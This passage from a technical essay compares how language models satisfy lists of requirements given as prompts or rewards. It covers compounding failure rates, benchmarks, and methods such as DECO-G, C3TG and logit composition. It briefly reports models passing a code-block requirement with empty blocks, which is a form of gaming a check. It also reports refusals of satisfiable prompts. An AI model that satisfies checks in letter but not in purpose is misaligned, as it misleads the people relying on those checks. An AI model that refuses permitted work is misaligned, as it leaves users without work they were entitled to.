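### What the model adds to the list

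A missing property should do less harm in a prompt than in a reward, because training rewards only the listed properties, whereas a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The model writes a text that fits both the task and the list, using what it learned in earlier training to supply what the list omits. If we ask for a patient summary of the migraine trial with the four properties from the first section, a model trained on many such summaries will probably mention that some people felt sick, although the list doesn't include this.

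To test this directly, researchers could give the same list of properties to one copy of a model as instructions and to another as a reward, then measure a property that isn't on the list. Nobody seems to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), which asked models for short Python programs and added one to six style instructions, such as a maximum line length. The share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as the number of instructions grew. But the prompts included the tests, so correctness was hardly left out of them.

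Models can also satisfy a listed requirement without serving its purpose. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with up to 12 requirements each, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid, and used programs to check the answers. One requirement was to include code blocks, and in 82% of the answers that passed this check, the blocks were empty. The models got no reward for passing the test, although their developers had probably rewarded them earlier for following instructions. The requirement also makes little sense in an essay about renewable energy, where the models had no code to include.

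The advantage of prompting shrinks if the developer searches for high-scoring texts. A developer who rewords the prompt until a judge's score stops rising, or who keeps the highest-scoring of 64 drafts, is again selecting texts by the listed properties alone.

A developer can say in the prompt which properties matter most, but the model may still trade them off differently. Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no text can satisfy, to see which requirements models drop. When a prompt required a word and banned one of its letters, the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. If a patient summary can't fit everything in 100 words, the model will likewise leave something out, and it may not be what the developer would have chosen.

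### Meeting every requirement at once

A weighted sum gives partial credit, but people who list requirements in a prompt usually want all of them met. If a model meets each requirement independently with probability p, it meets all n with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95, this is 60% for ten requirements and 36% for twenty, although the model meets 95% of the requirements on average in both cases. To meet all twenty 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one 99.5% of the time.

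Harada and colleagues measured this for writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. They added one to ten compatible instructions that a program can check, such as using a set number of bullet points or avoiding certain words. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to the rates in the second and third columns.

| Model | Follows a single instruction | Follows each of ten | Follows all ten | Predicted from single rate | Predicted from rate with ten |
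|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 78% | 100% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 4% | 39% | 5% |

The formula works well with the rate at which a model follows each instruction in a list of ten, but badly with the rate at which it follows an instruction given alone. Harada and colleagues, who used a separate rate for each instruction, found an average error of 2 percentage points with rates from lists of ten and 34 points with rates from single instructions. So instructions fail roughly independently, but each fails more often in a longer list.

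An average rate can also hide one requirement that nearly always fails. Given all six instructions about programming style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of them on average, which suggests that 26% of its programs would follow all six. Only 1% did, because the model kept to the maximum line length 2% of the time, compared with 97% when that was the only instruction. The instruction to include a licence notice may be the cause, because the notice's standard text has lines of up to 78 characters, and adding a comment mark and a space can push them past the limit of 79.

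A developer who relies on a model to check the results may miss such failures. On the writing tasks, 21% of answers appeared to follow all ten instructions when a program checked them, compared with 66% when GPT-4o did.

### Results for newer models

The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. Vasileva tested newer models on harder requirements, such as a sentence that correctly states its own length. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting 80% of the requirements over lists of one to twelve, and every requirement in 64% of the prompts. The share of prompts it satisfied completely fell below 50% at seven requirements. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

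With eight requirements, the models met 41% of them on average and all eight in 5.7% of cases. At a rate of 41%, the formula would give less than 0.1% for meeting all eight, so it can't be applied to an average over such different models. A few strong models presumably account for most of the complete successes. Within a model, the correlation between failures on two requirements averaged only 0.07. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between requirements that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences.

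Six or seven requirements is not a general limit, because the test used only requirements that a program could check. None of them concerns accuracy, tone or anything else about meaning, and many are stranger than what a real user would ask for. The results also depend on the settings. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its maximum output from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. About half of GPT-5.2's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals.

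Models can handle far longer lists when each item is simple. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models on writing business reports that had to contain up to 500 given keywords. When given all 500, the best models included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun with newer models in May 2026. The improvement in the title took about a year. Including every keyword is still hard. A model that includes each keyword 99.9% of the time would include all 500 in only 61% of its reports.

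Vasileva drew five answers per prompt from three models and counted a success if any answer met every requirement. GPT-5.2's success rate rose by at most 22 points. Five independent attempts would have added as many as 53, but the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Asking models to check and revise their own answers added 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.

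Telling the models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. This seems to conflict with Harada and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, followed all ten instructions 38% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3. R1 goes through the instructions one by one in its reasoning. Newer models may already do this without being told, in which case a planning prompt would add little.

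Training can raise the success rates. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, trained Qwen3 4B on 1,000 prompts with complex sets of constraints. Its pass rate on the rubrics for new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a model 60 times its size. On MultiChallenge, the test of long conversations that He and colleagues also used, its score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. Training on other lists can therefore make a model better at following a list it wasn't trained on.

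### Requirements that depend on one another

Some requirements apply only in certain cases, such as "If the trial found side effects, give the numbers for both groups", or only after an earlier step. ComplexBench, a test from 2024, includes sequences of steps, conditional requirements and nested combinations of these, and models do worse on them than on plain lists. But Harada and colleagues point out that those prompts also contain more instructions and may involve harder tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of conditions and ordering.

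In a simple example, dependence between steps lowers the average score but doesn't change the chance of complete success. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model succeeds at each step it can attempt 95% of the time. It completes all ten 60% of the time whether or not the steps depend on each other. But if each step is possible only after the previous one succeeds, the average share of completed steps falls from 95% to 76%, because one failure also rules out every later step.

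### Handling properties separately

If a long list makes each requirement less reliable, a developer can take some properties out of the prompt and deal with them in another way. Output format is a natural candidate because it has little to do with the content. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, gave the language model only the task. For each possible next token, a much simpler statistical model estimated the probability that the finished text would have the right format. Their system, DECO-G, then chose tokens by

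score = (language model's probability) × (probability of the right format)^γ

where γ sets the strength of the second factor. This resembles the formula for the best policy in training, but it applies the second factor at every token and needs no training of the language model.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to school mathematics problems. JSON is a strict data format, and the "set phrase" is "The final answer is".

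| How the model receives the format | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set phrase, in the prompt | 82.3 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| JSON, in the prompt | 51.8 | 74.8 | 61.4 |
| JSON, enforced by a program | 75.7 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Set phrase, handled by DECO-G | 85.2 | 88.6 | 91.7 |

Qwen3 8B produced valid JSON only 67% of the time when the prompt asked for it. Once a program enforced the format, its accuracy was the same as with the set phrase, so the low figures for JSON in the prompt don't show that formatting ruins a model's reasoning. For the other two models, enforced JSON did lower accuracy by 5 to 7 points. DECO-G also used the set phrase, so the first row is the fairest comparison. Its gain over that row is 1.2 to 5.0 points, smallest for the newest model.

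In another test, the models rated news summaries. With DECO-G, Qwen2.5 7B's ratings for consistency, fluency and relevance agreed better with people's ratings than when the format was in the prompt, but the correlation for coherence fell from 0.41 to 0.33. DECO-G also works only for properties that a simple pattern can describe, such as a closing phrase or a set of named fields, so it couldn't check whether the trial record supports a claim.

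A model can write a separate draft for each content property and then merge the drafts. Branch-Solve-Merge, a method from 2023, splits a task into parts, solves each one and combines the results. Merging is still a writing task with many requirements. If one 100-word draft of the migraine summary covers the main result and another covers the side effects, the model has to cut half the words and still cover both in 100 words.

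### Revising one attribute at a time

Another option is to write one draft and correct its properties in turn. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, did this for stories with requested levels of attributes such as joy, humour and formality:

1. Several versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned on texts with one attribute, jointly choose each word of the first draft.
2. Small classifiers score the draft on every attribute.
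3. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the largest deviations into an instruction, such as to make the text more humorous and keep its theme of courage.
4. The model rewrites the text, and the cycle repeats for up to three rounds.

Correcting one attribute can change others, so Li and colleagues score each rewrite by its distance from the requested levels plus a penalty for changing attributes that the round was not meant to alter. The penalty is larger for attributes that usually change along with the one being corrected.

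Classifiers found the requested attributes 90.4% of the time in C3TG's five-sentence stories and 89.5% of the time in those from an ordinary prompt. For longer stories, the figures were 85.6% and 80.0%. Very similar classifiers guided C3TG's rewriting, so the human ratings are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, five raters gave C3TG's short stories 4.74 for matching the requested attributes, against 4.73 for the ordinary prompt. The difference was larger for the longer stories (3.65 against 3.24), and the raters preferred the fluency of C3TG's stories at both lengths.

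C3TG helped more when the attributes conflicted. Li and colleagues asked for stories with a fear level of 0.7 and a joy level of 1.0. The average error was 0.08 with C3TG and 0.19 with a prompt. The attributes that should have stayed the same shifted by an average of 0.16 with C3TG and 0.25 with the prompt. Even with the penalty, C3TG's unwanted shifts were therefore twice as large as its error. This may be partly because the penalty compares each rewrite only with the previous draft, so small changes can add up over several rounds.

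Without the penalty, accuracy on the short stories fell from 90.4% to 78.5%, and the toxicity score rose from 0.12 to 0.36. Rechecking the properties that were already right is therefore worthwhile when revising a text one property at a time, by hand or with a model.

### Combining several models' predictions

C3TG's first draft combines the predictions of several models at each word. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, study a similar rule and prove when it produces the intended combination. They start with a base model and specialised versions of it. With two such versions, m₁ and m₂, the combined probability of the next token w is

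p(w) ∝ base(w) × [m₁(w)/base(w)] × [m₂(w)/base(w)]

To compute this, a program adds the two specialised models' log-probabilities, subtracts the base model's, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each ratio measures how much more or less probable the token is under a specialised model than under the base model.

The rule provably works under *joint factorizability*, which requires that each specialised model differs from the base model only within one stretch of the text, and that the stretches for different models never overlap. The start and end of a stretch can depend on the text so far. At any token, at most one specialised model differs from the base model, so the ratios for all the others are 1. The formula therefore gives that model's probabilities, or the base model's if none differs.

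For example, suppose the base model copies its input, one specialised model changes A to B, and the other changes C to D. Given the input CAT, only the C-to-D model differs from the base model at the first letter, only the A-to-B model differs at the second, and neither differs at the third. The combination writes DBT. Kumar and colleagues trained small models of this kind, and the combination made both changes correctly in every random string they tried. (A separate theorem covers strings in which the letters recur.)

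The condition fails when two models would change the same word. Suppose one model is specialised for precise wording and the other for plain wording, and the next word must fill the gap in "The tablet … people's migraines." The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next word | Base model | Precise model | Plain model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attenuated | 47.5% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
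| eased | 47.5% | 10% | 80% | 31% |
| stopped | 5% | 10% | 10% | 37% |

The most likely word is now "stopped", which is false and had a low probability under both specialised models. Each specialised model doubled the word's probability relative to the base model, so the rule multiplies it by four before rescaling. For each of the other two words, one specialised model raises the probability and the other lowers it by a larger factor.

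Properties such as plain wording, tone and accuracy affect words throughout a text, so the predictions of models specialised in them will often differ from the base model's at the same place. The condition is more likely to hold for local choices, such as what to call the drug and whether to write numbers as digits.

Kumar and colleagues extend their theorem to properties such as style, which may be separable in some abstract description of the text even if they affect the same words. In their proof, they treat the token-by-token rule as equivalent to applying the formula to whole texts. This is true only if the rescaling doesn't depend on what the model has written so far. In the example, the products add up to 0.54 at the word where the models disagree, but they would add up to 1 wherever the models agree. The extension therefore holds for a method that applies the formula to whole texts,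 but not in general for one that picks tokens one at a time.

Kumar and colleagues also combined two versions of Gemma 2 2B, one specialised in mathematics and one in programming. The combination solved 41.2% of school mathematics problems, compared with 50.2% for the mathematics model. In one programming test it solved 30.5%, compared with 24.4% for the programming model. The combination therefore kept much of both skills, but each test used one skill at a time, while a list of properties requires a single text to have several properties at once. When they added more specialised models, the combination often wrote gibberish after a complete answer, probably because the models would have stopped at different points.
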